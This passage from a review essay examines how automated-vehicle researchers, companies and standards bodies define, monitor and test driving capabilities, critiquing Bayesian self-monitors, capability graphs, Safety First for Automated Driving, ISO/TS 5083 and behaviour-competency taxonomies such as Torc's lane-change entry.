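The monitor is a Bayesian network, which calculates how likely a node is to be in each of several states, given the states of the nodes it depends on. Here each node could be "good", "probably good", "probably bad" or "bad". Experts wrote rules for how these states combine. Under one rule, motion control was "bad" if motion estimation was "good" and braking "probably good" but acceleration "bad". The software converted the rules into probabilities and gave each node a single percentage, where 100% means full belief that its quality is good.

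In the simulation, one or two of the four electric motors failed after 2 seconds. At 3.8 seconds the vehicle's estimate of its position became much noisier, as might happen when buildings block the satellite signal.

| Monitor's score | One motor failed | Two motors failed |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating | about 63% | about 37% |
| Motion control for following the speed, before the position noise | about 54% | below 34% |
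| Motion control for following the speed, lowest value after the noise | 34% | about 27% |

The motor failures hardly affected braking, because the vehicle also has hydraulic brakes. The braking score never fell below 90%, so the scores for stopping stayed much higher than those for following the speed. Schubert and colleagues suggest a cut-off of 50%. By that rule, the vehicle could have continued with one failed motor until the position estimate deteriorated, and should then have stopped.

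The result is sensible, and it shows why a monitor should judge each manoeuvre separately, because a vehicle that is no longer fit to continue may still be fit to stop. But the scores of 63% and 37% mostly repeat the experts' earlier ratings. The experts had rated three working motors as "probably good" and two as "probably bad". With the weights Schubert and colleagues chose, a node that is entirely "probably good" scores about 67% and one that is entirely "probably bad" scores about 33%. The simulation shows that the monitor can carry a judgement through the graph, but not that a vehicle with three motors can keep up its speed safely.

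The conclusion that the vehicle could still stop also depends on the simulation's assumption that the hydraulic brakes and all the control computers were faultless. Schubert and colleagues acknowledge that releasing a safety-critical system that relied on experts' intuition would be risky, and they want to replace the rules with measured relationships. Their rules are valid only for this scenario, and covering many scenarios in the same way would take an impractical number of rules.

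### Agreeing on what to measure

The prototype did not settle how a large team should choose what to measure. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (Schubert, Loba et al., 2026) describes a process for this, developed in a project with around 40 institutions. Safety engineers work down from the hazards, while the experts on each function work up from the ways that function can fail.

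Their example is a vehicle approaching a pedestrian on a crossing. The safety engineers want to monitor the probability that the vehicle fails to detect someone. The vehicle cannot measure this directly because it has no record of the people it fails to detect. The function experts therefore suggest substitutes, such as estimates of the perception model's uncertainty and conditions that affect how well the vehicle perceives, namely the time of day, the weather and its speed.

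Working upwards, the same experts think of direct sunlight, dirt or a plastic bag on the lens, overheating, and complete processor failure. A processor that has failed completely can't report it, so separate hardware has to check for a regular "heartbeat" signal. The vehicle must be able to notice each of these problems, and a team that only worked down from "detect pedestrians" might well have missed the plastic bag.

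A coordinator merges the suggestions into one log, and the system's architects work out whether the vehicle can supply each measurement. The process does not set thresholds for when a reading is bad enough for the vehicle to change its behaviour. The project also did not achieve full traceability. Its software tool let engineers explain in text why a measurement existed but did not formally link it to a requirement. Engineers on this large project therefore still had to trace part of the path by reading each other's comments, nine years after Nolte and colleagues traced the figure of 0.28 metres down a graph.

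### When the operating conditions change

Everything so far depends on somebody drawing the graph correctly. Jatzkowski and colleagues, who also work at Braunschweig, report that experts in their group had been drawing the graphs by hand, with few guidelines and no clear idea of where to start or when a graph was finished. The experts sometimes forgot crucial capabilities or dependencies.

Changes to the ODD make this worse. If the aFAS team had restored its original plan to let the vehicle use the right-hand lane, the vehicle would have had to detect traffic approaching from behind, judge gaps and recognise different lane markings. The engineers would have had to add these capabilities to every affected graph, and the graphs would have been inconsistent if they had missed a graph.

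Jatzkowski and colleagues (2021) propose generating the graphs from a knowledge base. For each behaviour, experts first draw a small base graph of the capabilities it requires in any setting. They start from the minimum surroundings that make the behaviour possible. Keeping in lane, for instance, needs a drivable surface with at least one lane and a boundary, such as a painted line, a kerb or a line on a digital map. From this the experts work out that the vehicle must perceive the course of the lane, estimate its position in the lane and its own motion, plan a path and control its sideways movement.

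The knowledge base also links things found on the road to the capabilities for dealing with them. A user selects a behaviour, a general setting such as "urban", and the features that occur there. If the user selects solid and dashed lane markings, the software adds the capability to perceive lane markings in general and the capabilities to perceive each type. It then adds whatever those capabilities depend on, and repeats this until the knowledge base lists no further dependencies. It logs each step so that a reviewer can see why a capability was added.

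The user also has to consider which features are absent. For example, if some roads in the domain have several lanes but no markings between them, the user must enter this explicitly, because the vehicle may need other capabilities on those roads.

Jatzkowski and colleagues generated graphs for several behaviours and a variety of road features. Experts who reviewed them found no missing capabilities or dependencies. The experts also compared them with some hand-drawn graphs, which had inconsistencies, missing dependencies and, in rare cases, missing capabilities. This is good evidence that the software applies existing knowledge more consistently than people do. It is weaker evidence that the knowledge is complete, because the paper does not report how many graphs the experts compared, and reviewers may overlook the same things as the experts who filled the knowledge base.

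Experts still have to draw the base graphs, decide which capability each road feature requires, enter the dependencies and review the results. They had no catalogue of driving capabilities to consult, so they relied on their own judgement for these entries. Jatzkowski and colleagues say that the graphs are certain to be correct if the knowledge base is correct and complete, but completeness was the difficult part to begin with. The method does, however, carry a correction to the knowledge base over to every affected graph.

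The first version also left out temporary changes to the road, such as road works, for simplicity. Its reason for leaving out weather is more debatable. Jatzkowski and colleagues argue that weather may affect how well a vehicle does something but does not create the need for a new capability. That is true of perceiving a lane marking in the rain. But rain also requires the vehicle to judge how slippery the road is and keep its sensors clear. A vehicle that drove only in dry weather would need neither capability, so a knowledge base that ignores weather would leave them out.

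The generated graphs are also too detailed for some purposes. The software adds a separate capability for each type of traffic sign, which helps engineers writing requirements. For monitoring, it is more useful to track whether the vehicle can still read signs at all. Jatzkowski and colleagues suggest generating the detailed graph first and then grouping or pruning its capabilities, perhaps automatically.

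### One graph for all driving

*How to Drive* (Pfab, Gehrke and Diermeyer, Technical University of Munich, 2024) takes the opposite approach to the ODD. Its single graph is meant to cover driving on public roads in any conditions, whether the driver is a person in the car, a remote operator or a computer.

Pfab and colleagues built the graph from six existing descriptions of driving rather than from scenarios. These included a standard definition of the driving task, models of human drivers and an overview of the software in automated vehicles. The researchers hoped that each description would fill gaps in the others. They first converted the descriptions into graphs, then reworded each item as an ability that did not depend on who or what was driving. Listening to a navigation system, for example, would become obtaining navigation information. They then merged the abilities that matched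 and grouped similar or very detailed ones to make the result usable.

They checked the graph by comparing it with a manoeuvre from the German driving test in which the learner turns the car around, with the modules of Autoware, an open-source package of self-driving software, and with a situation in which a remote operator has to help a vehicle past a badly parked car. The Autoware comparison was the most revealing. The graph included perceiving the state of the road surface, the weather and sounds, none of which appeared in the software's overview. But the graph listed traffic signs as a separate item and mentioned traffic lights only as an example under a broader heading.

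Pfab and colleagues consider the graph exhaustive to their knowledge, but their checks were too easy to pass. They counted checking the blind spot as covered because the graph includes perception in general. By that standard, a graph with a single item called "perception" would cover everything a driver needs to see. The graph is also independent of the ODD, so it gives no conditions or performance levels and cannot be used to judge whether a vehicle perceives well enough for a particular road.

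It could still be useful as a checklist. A team that had forgotten about sounds might see the item and think of sirens. But the check against the driving test shows that such a list can leave requirements unstated. The learner has to keep to the right-hand side of the road while reversing, which the graph does not mention. Pfab and colleagues found this requirement under obeying traffic rules, but only by going back to how they had built the graph.

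## What developers write down and what they leave unsaid: Safety First for Automated Driving

The capability graphs came from universities, but companies that build automated vehicles have also described what these vehicles must be able to do. *Safety First for Automated Driving* (Wood, Robbel and colleagues, 2019) is the work of engineers from eleven companies, including BMW, Daimler, Volkswagen, the Chinese technology company Baidu and the chipmaker Intel. It covers Levels 3 and 4 on the automation scale of SAE International, an engineering association. At Level 3, the system drives, but a person must take over when the system signals. At Level 4, the system must reach a safe state by itself if nobody takes over.

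### From twelve principles to thirteen capabilities

Wood and colleagues start from the goal of a "positive risk balance", meaning that automated vehicles should be safer overall than the average human driver, even if they do slightly worse in some rare situations. They set out twelve principles, drawn mainly from publications by public authorities and consumer associations. One principle is that a vehicle should recognise the limits of its ODD and either compensate or ask the driver to take over in good time. Another is that other road users should find its behaviour easy to understand and predict.

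To follow the principles, a vehicle needs thirteen capabilities. Seven "fail-safe" capabilities cover normal driving: determining location, perceiving relevant objects, predicting what they will do, planning a lawful path without collisions, carrying out the plan, communicating with other road users, and detecting when performance falls below the specification. A vehicle can do without one of these if the loss matters little or if the six "fail-degraded" capabilities cover it. The fail-degraded capabilities must keep working after a failure until the vehicle has stopped safely or a person has taken over. They include changing safely between modes, detecting that the fallback mode is unavailable, and driving within tighter limits. The paper's example system for motorways drives at up to 130 km/h but slows to 80 km/h if something impairs a sensor's view.

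Wood and colleagues place twenty kinds of "element", such as sensors, drive planning and motion actuators, below the capabilities. They use a matrix to trace each capability back to the principles and a diagram to assign capabilities to elements. These confirm that every capability has elements to implement it and that every element serves a capability. But like the York argument pattern, they would not reveal a missing capability if its elements were missing too. Wood and colleagues call the capabilities "necessary but not sufficient" and expect each product to need more.

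*Safety First for Automated Driving* deliberately leaves out capabilities for recovering from a degraded mode, on the grounds that they are not directly relevant to safety. This is questionable. The motorway system it describes may return to normal operation once the impaired sensor has been cleaned. If the vehicle wrongly registers the sensor as clean, it will speed up again while the sensor is still impaired. The capability to detect poor performance should prevent this, but only if its designers have considered recovery.

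### Following one capability down

At the top level, Safety First for Automated Driving states that the vehicle should be able to determine whether its location is inside an ODD tied to particular places, such as motorways. This matters for safety because a driver must not be able to switch the system on where it was not designed to work.

Wood and colleagues list the elements a vehicle needs to determine its location: sensors that observe the surroundings, a detailed map, satellite positioning, an estimate of the vehicle's own motion, and software to combine them. The vehicle can match either its satellite coordinates or landmarks its sensors detect to the map. Satellite positioning fails in tunnels and cameras depend on the light, so they suggest that one method may not be enough and that using both can help.

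The analysis then goes a level further, to the map features that the vehicle must be able to rely on, such as guardrails, light poles and signs. Its sensors must be able to detect them, they must rarely change, and somebody must be able to check that the map is accurate and recent. If a crash removes a stretch of guardrail, a vehicle that uses the guardrail to locate itself may misjudge its position. Wood and colleagues therefore want road authorities to share their construction plans with map providers. This finding is useful because the vehicle's capability depends on an organisation that would not appear in a list of the vehicle's parts.

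The description of localization in *Safety First for Automated Driving* leaves out the figures and the finished list of map features that a project would need. The vehicle must know its location "as precisely as required depending on the system design". The method for compiling the complete list of reliable map features is "project-specific". When the satellite signal is missing, the vehicle can use its inertial sensors, but only "briefly".

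To judge whether "briefly" is long enough, an engineer needs to know the sensor, the speed, the length of the tunnel and the precision required. The vehicle works out its position by integrating acceleration twice, so a constant acceleration error of *a* produces a position error of ½*at*² after *t* seconds. If, for example, the error is 0.02 m/s², a car that takes about 28 seconds to drive through a one-kilometre tunnel at 130 km/h will have an estimated position that is wrong by about 8 metres at the end. That may be accurate enough to tell whether the car is still on the motorway, but not to keep it in its lane.

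The paper's four example systems give some idea of how much these needs vary.

| Example system | Maximum speed | What it needs to know about its location |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic Jam Pilot | 60 km/h | Whether it is on a motorway, for which recognising the type of road might be enough |
| Highway Pilot | 130 km/h | Its position on the map, more precisely across the road than along it |
| Urban Pilot | 70 km/h | A precise position in both directions, for example to measure the distance to a stop line |
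| Car Park Pilot | 10 km/h | A precise position in both directions, in garages where satellite positioning works poorly |

The examples include an outcome and many of the conditions, but not the level of performance that Wasson's definition of a capability also requires. A tester would have to decide what "high" precision means before failing a vehicle for lacking it.

The list of thirteen capabilities omits some that the examples need. The Traffic Jam Pilot works only in daylight, without rain and above freezing, but the list doesn't mention detecting rain, dusk or frost. A reader has to infer the need for this detection from the rule that drivers may activate the system only inside its ODD, or find it in the description of the mode-changing software, where Wood and colleagues call sensing all the ODD's requirements "crucial". The elements imply other capabilities, such as hearing the signal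 at a railway crossing, keeping the windscreen clear so that a person can take over, and checking the tyre pressure and the doors. The engineers clearly know about these capabilities, but an analyst who worked only from the list could miss them.

### What ISO did with the list

Wood and colleagues intended to propose a later version as an international standard. In December 2020, ISO published a technical report, ISO/TR 4804, *Road vehicles — Safety and cybersecurity for automated driving systems* (ISO, 2020). ISO kept the positive risk balance, the use of development examples, and principles such as "safe operation" and "behaviour in traffic".

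ISO withdrew the report in April 2025 and replaced it with a technical specification, ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (ISO, 2025). ISO lists the addition of objectives and requirements among the main changes. However, the headings that mention capabilities, such as "ADS feature description with capabilities" and "Safety capabilities", are all labelled "Example solution", and the requirements and recommendations have separate headings. This suggests that ISO offers a list of capabilities as one optional way to meet the requirements. ISO marked the specification for revision in December 2025, so this may change.

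*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) describes ISO/TS 5083 as extending the principles of ISO 26262 to automated driving in which the driver is no longer the fallback. That description fits Level 4, but at Level 3 a person must still respond to takeover requests. At both levels, developers need to know what the driver used to do.

### Details that people fill in

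A person driving from York to London needs to know little more than the destination and will "fill in" the details on the way, as McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) note in *The Safety of Autonomy*. When a machine drives, someone must either decide those details in advance or leave the machine to decide them. McDermid and colleagues consider this the most fundamental challenge in assuring autonomous systems, because a machine lacks the understanding of the world that people acquire as they grow up.

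Developers cannot recover all the details by asking drivers. In *An Enhanced Vehicle Control Model for Assessing Highly Automated Driving Safety*, Monkhouse, Habli and McDermid (2020) point out that experienced drivers take the task for granted and would probably struggle to describe every action and concept they use. Machine learning also lets developers build a system without filling in the details, because they train it on examples rather than defining its objectives directly. A team can train a pedestrian detector, for instance, without writing down everything that should count as a pedestrian.

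Intermediate steps are easy to overlook when their results look like measurements. In an example from McDermid and colleagues, a system uses a barometer to find its altitude. The barometer measures only air pressure, so the system also has to correct for temperature and for areas of high and low pressure. An engineer who writes "measure altitude" implies the capability to make these corrections without stating it.

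Even a long description of the operating conditions does not tell developers everything the vehicle must be able to do. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) observes that ODD specifications generally do not define the behavioural competencies expected within the domain. If an ODD includes roundabouts, developers know that the vehicle must use them, but they still have to work out that it must judge gaps in the circulating traffic.

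*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) uses potholes to show how an omission in the requirements carries through to the vehicle under ISO 26262. If no requirement mentions bad road surfaces, the vehicle will have no mechanism to deal with them.

### The driver's place in the risk rating

Older safety analyses also relied on the driver when parts failed. The ISO 26262 ratings that set priorities for the protective vehicle depend partly on controllability. Monkhouse and colleagues point out that this lets analysts count on a driver's ability to keep a failure from causing a crash.

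Suppose a car's power steering cuts out on a gentle bend. An analyst may judge that most drivers would feel the wheel become heavy, turn it harder and stay in their lane, and may therefore give the failure a mild rating. The analysis relies on the driver to detect the failure, judge how much more force the bend requires and apply it, but records only a single controllability rating. If developers remove the driver and reuse the analysis, the rating will be wrong and they will have no list of the capabilities they need to replace.

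Monkhouse and colleagues trace this reliance to the Vienna Convention, a treaty on road traffic that requires every moving vehicle to have a driver who can control it at all times. Assuming that a driver was present also made it reasonable to deal with many faults by switching off the faulty function until someone repaired it, since the car lost only a convenience. But switching off automated driving when nobody is at the wheel leaves the car without a driver. The fail-degraded capabilities in *Safety First for Automated Driving* are there to prevent this.

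Relying on the driver can be a mistake even when one is present. Monkhouse and colleagues cite research suggesting that automation may make drivers worse at identifying hazards, reacting to them and taking back control. A feature that leaves the driver responsible for the hardest situations may therefore need the capability to check that the driver is ready for them.

### Writing down who does what

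Monkhouse and colleagues wanted a model of how people and machines share driving. They began with a diagram from MISRA, a British consortium on vehicle software, in which a single box represented the driver's control of the vehicle. Dividing the box between human and machine only made the diagram more complicated, so they replaced it with three levels from the psychologist John Michon's 1985 model.

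At the strategic level, a driver plans the route and allows for traffic. The manoeuvring level covers tasks that last a few seconds, such as negotiating a junction or choosing a speed for the conditions. At the control level, the driver steers, accelerates and brakes. Information passes between the levels. On a cold day, for example, a driver who knows the road may be slippery will limit how sharply they steer and brake.

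The model also includes a comparator, in which a person or machine checks what it perceives against what it expected and updates its picture of the situation. Considering this step may help an analyst think of capabilities that a list of manoeuvres would omit, such as noticing that the road is more slippery than it looked. Monkhouse and colleagues applied the model to three driver assistance systems and concluded that it showed potential for identifying hazards, but that analysts would need a method to go with it.

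Monkhouse's doctoral thesis, *Conceptualising automated driving shared control hazard causes* (2022), develops such a method. It includes a taxonomy of behavioural competencies at the strategic, manoeuvring and control levels, plus a group for before and after driving. The analyst selects the competencies relevant to a feature and assigns responsibility for each. The analyst then uses STPA, a form of hazard analysis that examines how control actions can become unsafe, to look for ways that sharing control could lead to harm.

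When a motorway assistant steers and controls the car's speed while a person supervises, one competency might be choosing a speed to suit the road surface. The designers may assume that the driver will do this, while the driver assumes that the car is doing it. Writing down who is responsible exposes the misunderstanding. The record also helps if the company later removes the driver, because developers must then build each of the driver's competencies into the machine, give it to somebody else or make it unnecessary by restricting the ODD.

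The group for before and after driving is a sensible addition, since people notice a flat tyre or an open door before they set off. Wood and colleagues included similar checks, but put them under an element called "vehicle state" rather than in their list of capabilities.

Monkhouse tested the method on features with several levels of automation and worked with engineers from Oxbotica, a British developer of self-driving software, on a highly automated system. The thesis presents the result as a proof of concept that needs further evaluation in product development. Analysts would also benefit from comparing the taxonomy with other lists, including those from standards bodies.

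### Why developers publish less than they know

Developers may have done more analysis than a short public list shows. Wood and colleagues say companies must expand the paper's approach for each system, and much of that work would be in internal documents. The eleven companies also could not have chosen one figure to suit both a parking system that drives at 10 km/h and a motorway system that drives at 130 km/h.

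Liability is another likely reason. The paper disclaims any warranty of accuracy or completeness, and each company reserves the right to choose its own standards and processes. Wood and colleagues do not explain this caution, but if they had published a minimum level of performance, an injured person's lawyers could have used it against a company whose car did not meet it.

Companies also have commercial reasons to keep details confidential. In *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework*, Wagner and Carlan (2024) publish the first nine levels of the safety case template that their firm, Edge Case Research, developed. They argue that safety should be a condition for deploying autonomous vehicles rather than a competitive advantage. But even their paper describes only the top-level argument, and not the framework's catalogue of patterns for lower-level arguments.

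Designs also change, and Wagner and Carlan want developers to update the safety argument after every safety-relevant change. They warn that an argument that no longer matches the system gives a false sense of safety. A detailed public list of capabilities would need similar updates. Wood and colleagues expect software updates and replacement parts to produce many versions of each system, all of which developers will have to verify and validate.

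These are good reasons to withhold performance thresholds, sensor designs and test results, but weaker reasons not to name a capability. Stating that a car must detect rain reveals no trade secret, and the statement will remain true through most redesigns. Companies can also show regulators unpublished documents, but Wagner and Carlan report that regulators often receive "incomplete and optimistic views of risk".

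It is hard to say how often developers leave capabilities implicit. McDermid, Monkhouse and their colleagues argue from examples and from the nature of driving. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* states that ODD specifications generally leave out competencies, but this is a judgement rather than a count. The comparison of hand-drawn and generated graphs by Jatzkowski and colleagues does not give a rate either. A count would require access to internal documents, since public ones leave out some things that developers know. Researchers would also need an independent list of capabilities to compare those documents with.

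## Lists of driving competencies in standards: from "lane change" to a test that can be failed

Regulators, standards bodies and industry groups have published lists of the behavioural competencies that automated vehicles need. Developers can check their own documents against these lists for omissions. But an entry may be as short as "lane change", and a vehicle cannot fail a test of it until somebody adds the conditions, measurements and limits.

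### The early American lists

PATH, a transport research programme at the University of California, published an early list in 2015. It had 24 competencies, which PATH considered necessary but by no means sufficient for driving on public roads (Rao, Deosthale and colleagues, 2021, *An Approach for the Selection and Description of Elements*). Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, later started from a PATH list of 28 and added 19 of its own.

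*A Framework for Automated Driving System Testable Cases and Scenarios* (Thorn, Kimmel and Chaka, 2018) builds on PATH's work and was written for the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Thorn and colleagues chose three kinds of ADS, including a driverless taxi, and wrote a baseline ODD for each. They then listed the objects and events that each system could meet in its ODD and matched them with suitable responses. If another vehicle cuts in on a motorway, for example, the ADS might slow down, stop, follow it or change lanes. This gave 19 competencies, nearly all for detecting and responding to objects and events, alongside a separate list of manoeuvres such as parking and changing lanes.

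Comparing the contents of lists is a better way to judge their coverage than counting entries, because one list may split a competency that another treats as a single entry. Rao and colleagues' combined version of the PATH and Waymo lists has separate entries for detecting traffic signals and responding to them, whereas the PATH list that Thorn and colleagues reproduce has one entry for both. The lists also differ in what they cover. Waymo's list included responding to citizens who direct traffic after a crash, which PATH's did not. Thorn and colleagues' own list included the "cut-out", in which the vehicle ahead leaves the lane and reveals something in front of it, while the PATH and Waymo lists had no separate entry for it.

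To decide what to test first, Thorn and colleagues looked at how often human drivers have each kind of crash and how severe those crashes are. Vehicles changing lanes in the same direction accounted for 7.6% of two-vehicle crashes in their data. Rao and colleagues caution that automated vehicles may crash in different ways than people do. Testing competencies could therefore reveal problems that are rare in human crash statistics.

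### A lane-change test with a blank in it

Thorn and colleagues describe a test by the manoeuvre, the ODD conditions, the objects and events, and any failure the testers introduce, such as unplugging the satellite antenna. One of their sample tests is a lane change at 15 mph (24 km/h) on a straight street. Two cars are in the right-hand lane, and the test vehicle has to move into that lane to reach its destination. It can merge between the two cars, behind them or ahead of them, and it passes if it stays at least "X" metres away. Thorn and colleagues don't give a value for X, so testers can't yet fail a vehicle for merging too close.

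The draft also contains a mistake in its rules for ending a trial. The two cars start about 3 metres apart and keep roughly that distance, so an ordinary car could not fit between them. The instructions end a trial only when the vehicle merges between the cars or the safety driver intervenes. A vehicle that merged behind both cars would meet one of the pass criteria, but the trial would not formally end. Physical testing would probably have exposed this, but the project did not include any.

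The procedure also excludes rain, snow and fog, and requires daylight unless a test specifies otherwise. A pass would therefore be evidence of how the system performs on dry roads in daylight. Thorn and colleagues acknowledge that road and traffic conditions vary so much that testing them all may be infeasible, and suggest choosing scenarios by risk.

### What later standards leave to the user

The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC, 2021) published a best practice for vehicles that only an ADS drives. It provides common terms, a basic set of behaviours and a way to derive measurements from those behaviours. Developers divide the driving task into behaviours, check that these correspond to the basic set, and link them to key scenarios in their own ODD. AVSC calls the result a "directional indication" of safety and a starting point for further assessment. That seems about right, because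 a vehicle that changes lanes badly in several ordinary scenarios is probably not ready, but one that does well may still fail in an untested scenario.

*Behaviour taxonomy for automated driving system (ADS) applications* (BSI Flex 1891, 2025), from BSI, the British national standards body, describes the behaviour of all road users in terms of signalling, positioning and manoeuvre. It adds situation awareness for the competencies of an ADS. Developers can therefore use much the same vocabulary for their own vehicle's lane change and another car's cut-in. The specification also provides a format for recording a competency.

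BSI Flex 1891 does not cover how to choose competencies for a scenario or how to test the ADS's response. A team that follows it should have a consistent description of "lane change", but will still have to work out which scenarios require one and what counts as a failure. The document also excludes remote operation and data logging. BSI consulted the public on the first version until 31 July 2025 in preparation for version 2.0.

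SAE International's *Dynamic Driving Task Assessment (DA) Metrics for Automated Driving Systems* (2025), or J3237, provides metrics for measuring driving performance. It leaves users to set the limits, and does not explain how to apply the metrics in practice or specify which manoeuvre the vehicle should perform. SAE International says the set is not necessarily comprehensive. The metrics also do not cover fallback, which is what happens when the automated driving system can no longer continue normally.

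No single limit would suit both car parks and motorways, but letting users choose means two companies could use the same metric and reach opposite results. If one requires a gap of 1 second and the other 2 seconds, a vehicle that merges with a gap of 1.5 seconds passes the first company's test and fails the second's. SAE International expects limits to come eventually from experience, research, industry practice or regulation, although many laws set only general goals.

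Human driving is another possible source. AVSC (2023) describes how developers can compare the predictability and similarity of an ADS's behaviour with that of the human drivers around it. The public would find this comparison easy to understand. But many people follow too closely, so a limit based on typical driving could be unsafe. AVSC refers to "competent and safe" human behaviour, which means someone must first decide whose driving qualifies.

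### The same words for different things

Stettinger, Weissensteiner and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the potential of standardized behaviour competencies in automated driving systems*, report that many regulations and standards use competencies in a "non-harmonized manner". For example, Thorn and colleagues call a lane change a tactical manoeuvre, while BSI treats a manoeuvre as one aspect of a behaviour. In *From Operational Design Domain to Action*, a manoeuvre is a single control action, such as applying the brakes, and a lane change is a behaviour.

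Stettinger and colleagues argue that standardised competencies would have practical advantages throughout an ADS's life and for everyone involved in producing it. An approval agency, for instance, could compare two companies' lane-change results without first working out what each company had counted as a lane change. The core of their proposal is a pool of manoeuvres that a vehicle could combine to drive any route. They specify each manoeuvre by its initial condition, the expected manoeuvre and its final condition. They also want competencies to be robust, ethical and lawful.

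Checking whether the listed competencies can be combined to drive any route is a clearer test of whether the list is complete than the other documents offer. But it tests only whether the vehicle can reach its destination, so it would not reveal that the list omits stopping safely after a sensor failure.

Harmonisation could also make omissions harder to notice. Thorn and colleagues could find differences between the early lists because separate groups had compiled them. If every developer and approval agency worked from one list, they would all share its gaps. It would be safer to standardise the terms and format first, and keep comparing the contents with lists from elsewhere.

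### "Lane change" in the Torc taxonomy

The taxonomy in *From Operational Design Domain to Action* comes closer to a complete test. Three engineers at Torc Robotics, which develops self-driving lorries, published it in August 2026. It has 21 behaviours: eight for motorways, eight for towns and five for hubs, the depots where vehicles queue and dock. The paper's example of a full competency is a lane change in rain at 105 km/h with a target gap of 2 seconds, or about 58 metres at that speed.

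Each behaviour is described under five headings, beginning with the trigger. For a lane change, the trigger is a route or an obstacle that requires the vehicle to move into the next lane.

The second heading covers entry and exit. The vehicle may begin a lane change when the road layout and signs permit it and the time to collision in the target lane is above a minimum. Time to collision is the distance between two vehicles divided by their speed of approach. The manoeuvre is over when the vehicle is centred in its new lane, its sideways acceleration has fallen below a comfort limit and it no longer has to respond to traffic in the old lane.

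These exit conditions describe only a successful lane change. If another car suddenly accelerates into the gap, the vehicle needs to be able to abort the lane change and return to its original lane. Thorn and colleagues included aborting a lane change among their responses in 2018, but the Torc entry does not mention it.

The entry also divides the task into control of speed and sideways movement. The vehicle has to match the speed of the target lane before it moves over, and limit its sideways acceleration and how abruptly that acceleration changes. The part on speed sets a minimum time to collision and a minimum time gap, but only relative to the vehicle ahead in the target lane. A time gap is the time the following vehicle would take to cover the distance to the one in front. Both minimums are necessary. Two cars travelling 5 metres apart at the same speed are not approaching each other,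 so their time to collision is infinite, but the car behind would have almost no time to react if the one in front braked.

Vehicles approaching from behind appear only under the third heading, detection. The autonomous vehicle must determine whether the next lane is occupied, whether neighbouring vehicles are signalling, and its time to collision with approaching vehicles.

The fourth heading lists three of SAE International's metrics, for lane departure after the merge, excessive acceleration and too small a safety margin in the target lane. All three are "black-box" metrics, meaning testers can calculate them without data from the ADS. The last heading describes how conditions change the limits. For example, the minimum gaps grow in rain, fog or darkness, and a narrower lane changes how abruptly the vehicle may move sideways.

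### Rain at night

The engineers then apply the entry to a particular case. A vehicle is in the left lane of a three-lane motorway with lanes 3.6 metres wide. It is dark and raining, and the road has a friction coefficient of 0.6. An obstacle blocks the vehicle's lane, so it must move to the centre lane, but another vehicle is cutting in there with an initial time to collision of 1.5 seconds.

| Pass criterion | What the example specifies | What the tester must still supply |
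|---|---|---|
| Time to collision in the target lane | At least the normal minimum plus 20% for rain and darkness | The normal minimum |
| Sideways acceleration | No more than a limit that suits the friction of the road | The limit |
| Position after the lane change | Close to the centre of the lane within 3 seconds | How close |

The 20% is only an illustration, and the engineers say the real figure depends on the ODD and the system. The criteria are still a clear improvement on the words "lane change", because once a company fills in the three missing numbers, a tester can measure the result and fail the vehicle. The criteria do not mention the time gap, although one of the listed failures, merging "below minimum gap", may be meant to cover it.

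If the normal minimum time to collision is 2 seconds, the minimum for a rainy night is 2.4 seconds, and the vehicle must not change lanes while the other vehicle is only 1.5 seconds away. Any normal minimum above 1.25 seconds rules out an immediate lane change. The vehicle then has to brake for the obstacle and wait, which the example leaves out.

The pass criteria cover only a lane change that takes place, so it is unclear whether a vehicle that stops safely behind the obstacle has passed. The taxonomy has a separate entry for emergency braking, but neither that entry nor the one for lane changes describes how the vehicle should decide, early enough, to stop looking for a gap and start braking.

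The limit on sideways acceleration raises a similar problem. With a friction coefficient of 0.6, the tyres can produce about 0.6 × 9.8 = 5.9 m/s² of total acceleration, shared between steering and braking. If the sideways acceleration follows a smooth sine curve, moving 3.6 metres in 4 seconds requires a peak of about 1.4 m/s². Doing it in 2 seconds requires about 5.7 m/s², which leaves almost no grip for braking. A safe limit therefore depends on how hard the vehicle may have to brake during the lane change. The vehicle also needs to estimate how slippery the road is, an implied capability that is not listed under detection.

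### What the detail costs

The rainy night is one of a great many scenarios. The engineers generate them by combining each behaviour with conditions from the six layers of a model developed in PEGASUS, a German research project. The layers are road geometry, road furniture and rules, temporary changes, moving objects, environmental conditions and digital information.

If each of the six layers could take only three values, there would be 3⁶ = 729 combinations for each behaviour and 15,309 for all 21. Three values per layer is a low estimate, because the environmental layer alone includes weather, light and friction. If each of these had three values, that layer would have 27 settings, and the totals would rise to 6,561 for each behaviour and 137,781 overall.

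Many combinations make no sense, such as docking at a depot on a motorway, and analysts can remove them, as the team working on the protective vehicle did with its malfunctions. Testers can also require only that every pair of values appear in at least one test. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* mentions combinatorial criteria as a more practical alternative to testing everything. With six layers of three values each, 12 well-chosen combinations cover all the pairs, which makes 252 tests for the 21 behaviours.

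This saves a lot of testing, but it misses more than half of the 540 possible sets of three values from different layers, because 12 tests can include at most 240 of them. A vehicle might be tested with a close cut-in on a rainy night, and with a close cut-in in a narrow lane, but never with a close cut-in in a narrow lane on a rainy night. A team that tests this way still has to use its hazard analysis to pick out dangerous combinations and add them to the tests.

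### A target for coverage

The taxonomy can also help a company find gaps in the tests it has done. The Torc engineers suggest labelling recorded drives with the behaviour the vehicle performed and the conditions. A company might find that it has recorded thousands of lane changes in dry weather and none in rain at night. The engineers propose a score for this coverage but have not yet defined one.

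Even a perfect score would cover only the behaviours on the list. The taxonomy has no entry for road works, although one of the six layers covers temporary changes to the road. It also has no separate entries for school buses, animals or officials directing traffic, all of which Thorn and colleagues had listed eight years earlier. Responding to emergency vehicles appears only under motorways, although these vehicles also use urban roads. The engineers say they derived the behaviours systematically from the layers, but they show the derivation only for the three domains, not for the individual behaviours.

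The engineers call their taxonomy illustrative and "not a complete or comprehensive work". They say that it sets no standard of care, does not specify any product or validation process that Torc uses, and uses words such as "safety" only as categories. It would therefore be unfair to treat a missing entry as evidence that Torc's vehicles lack the capability. The engineers report that the taxonomy already serves as the specification for rule-based software that chooses a vehicle's path, which is evidence that the list is usable but does not show that it is complete.

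A company that uses the list as a target could look first at the recordings that fit none of the labels. These would include a vehicle moving slowly past a row of traffic cones, and the company could add an entry for that maneuver.

### Between the behaviours

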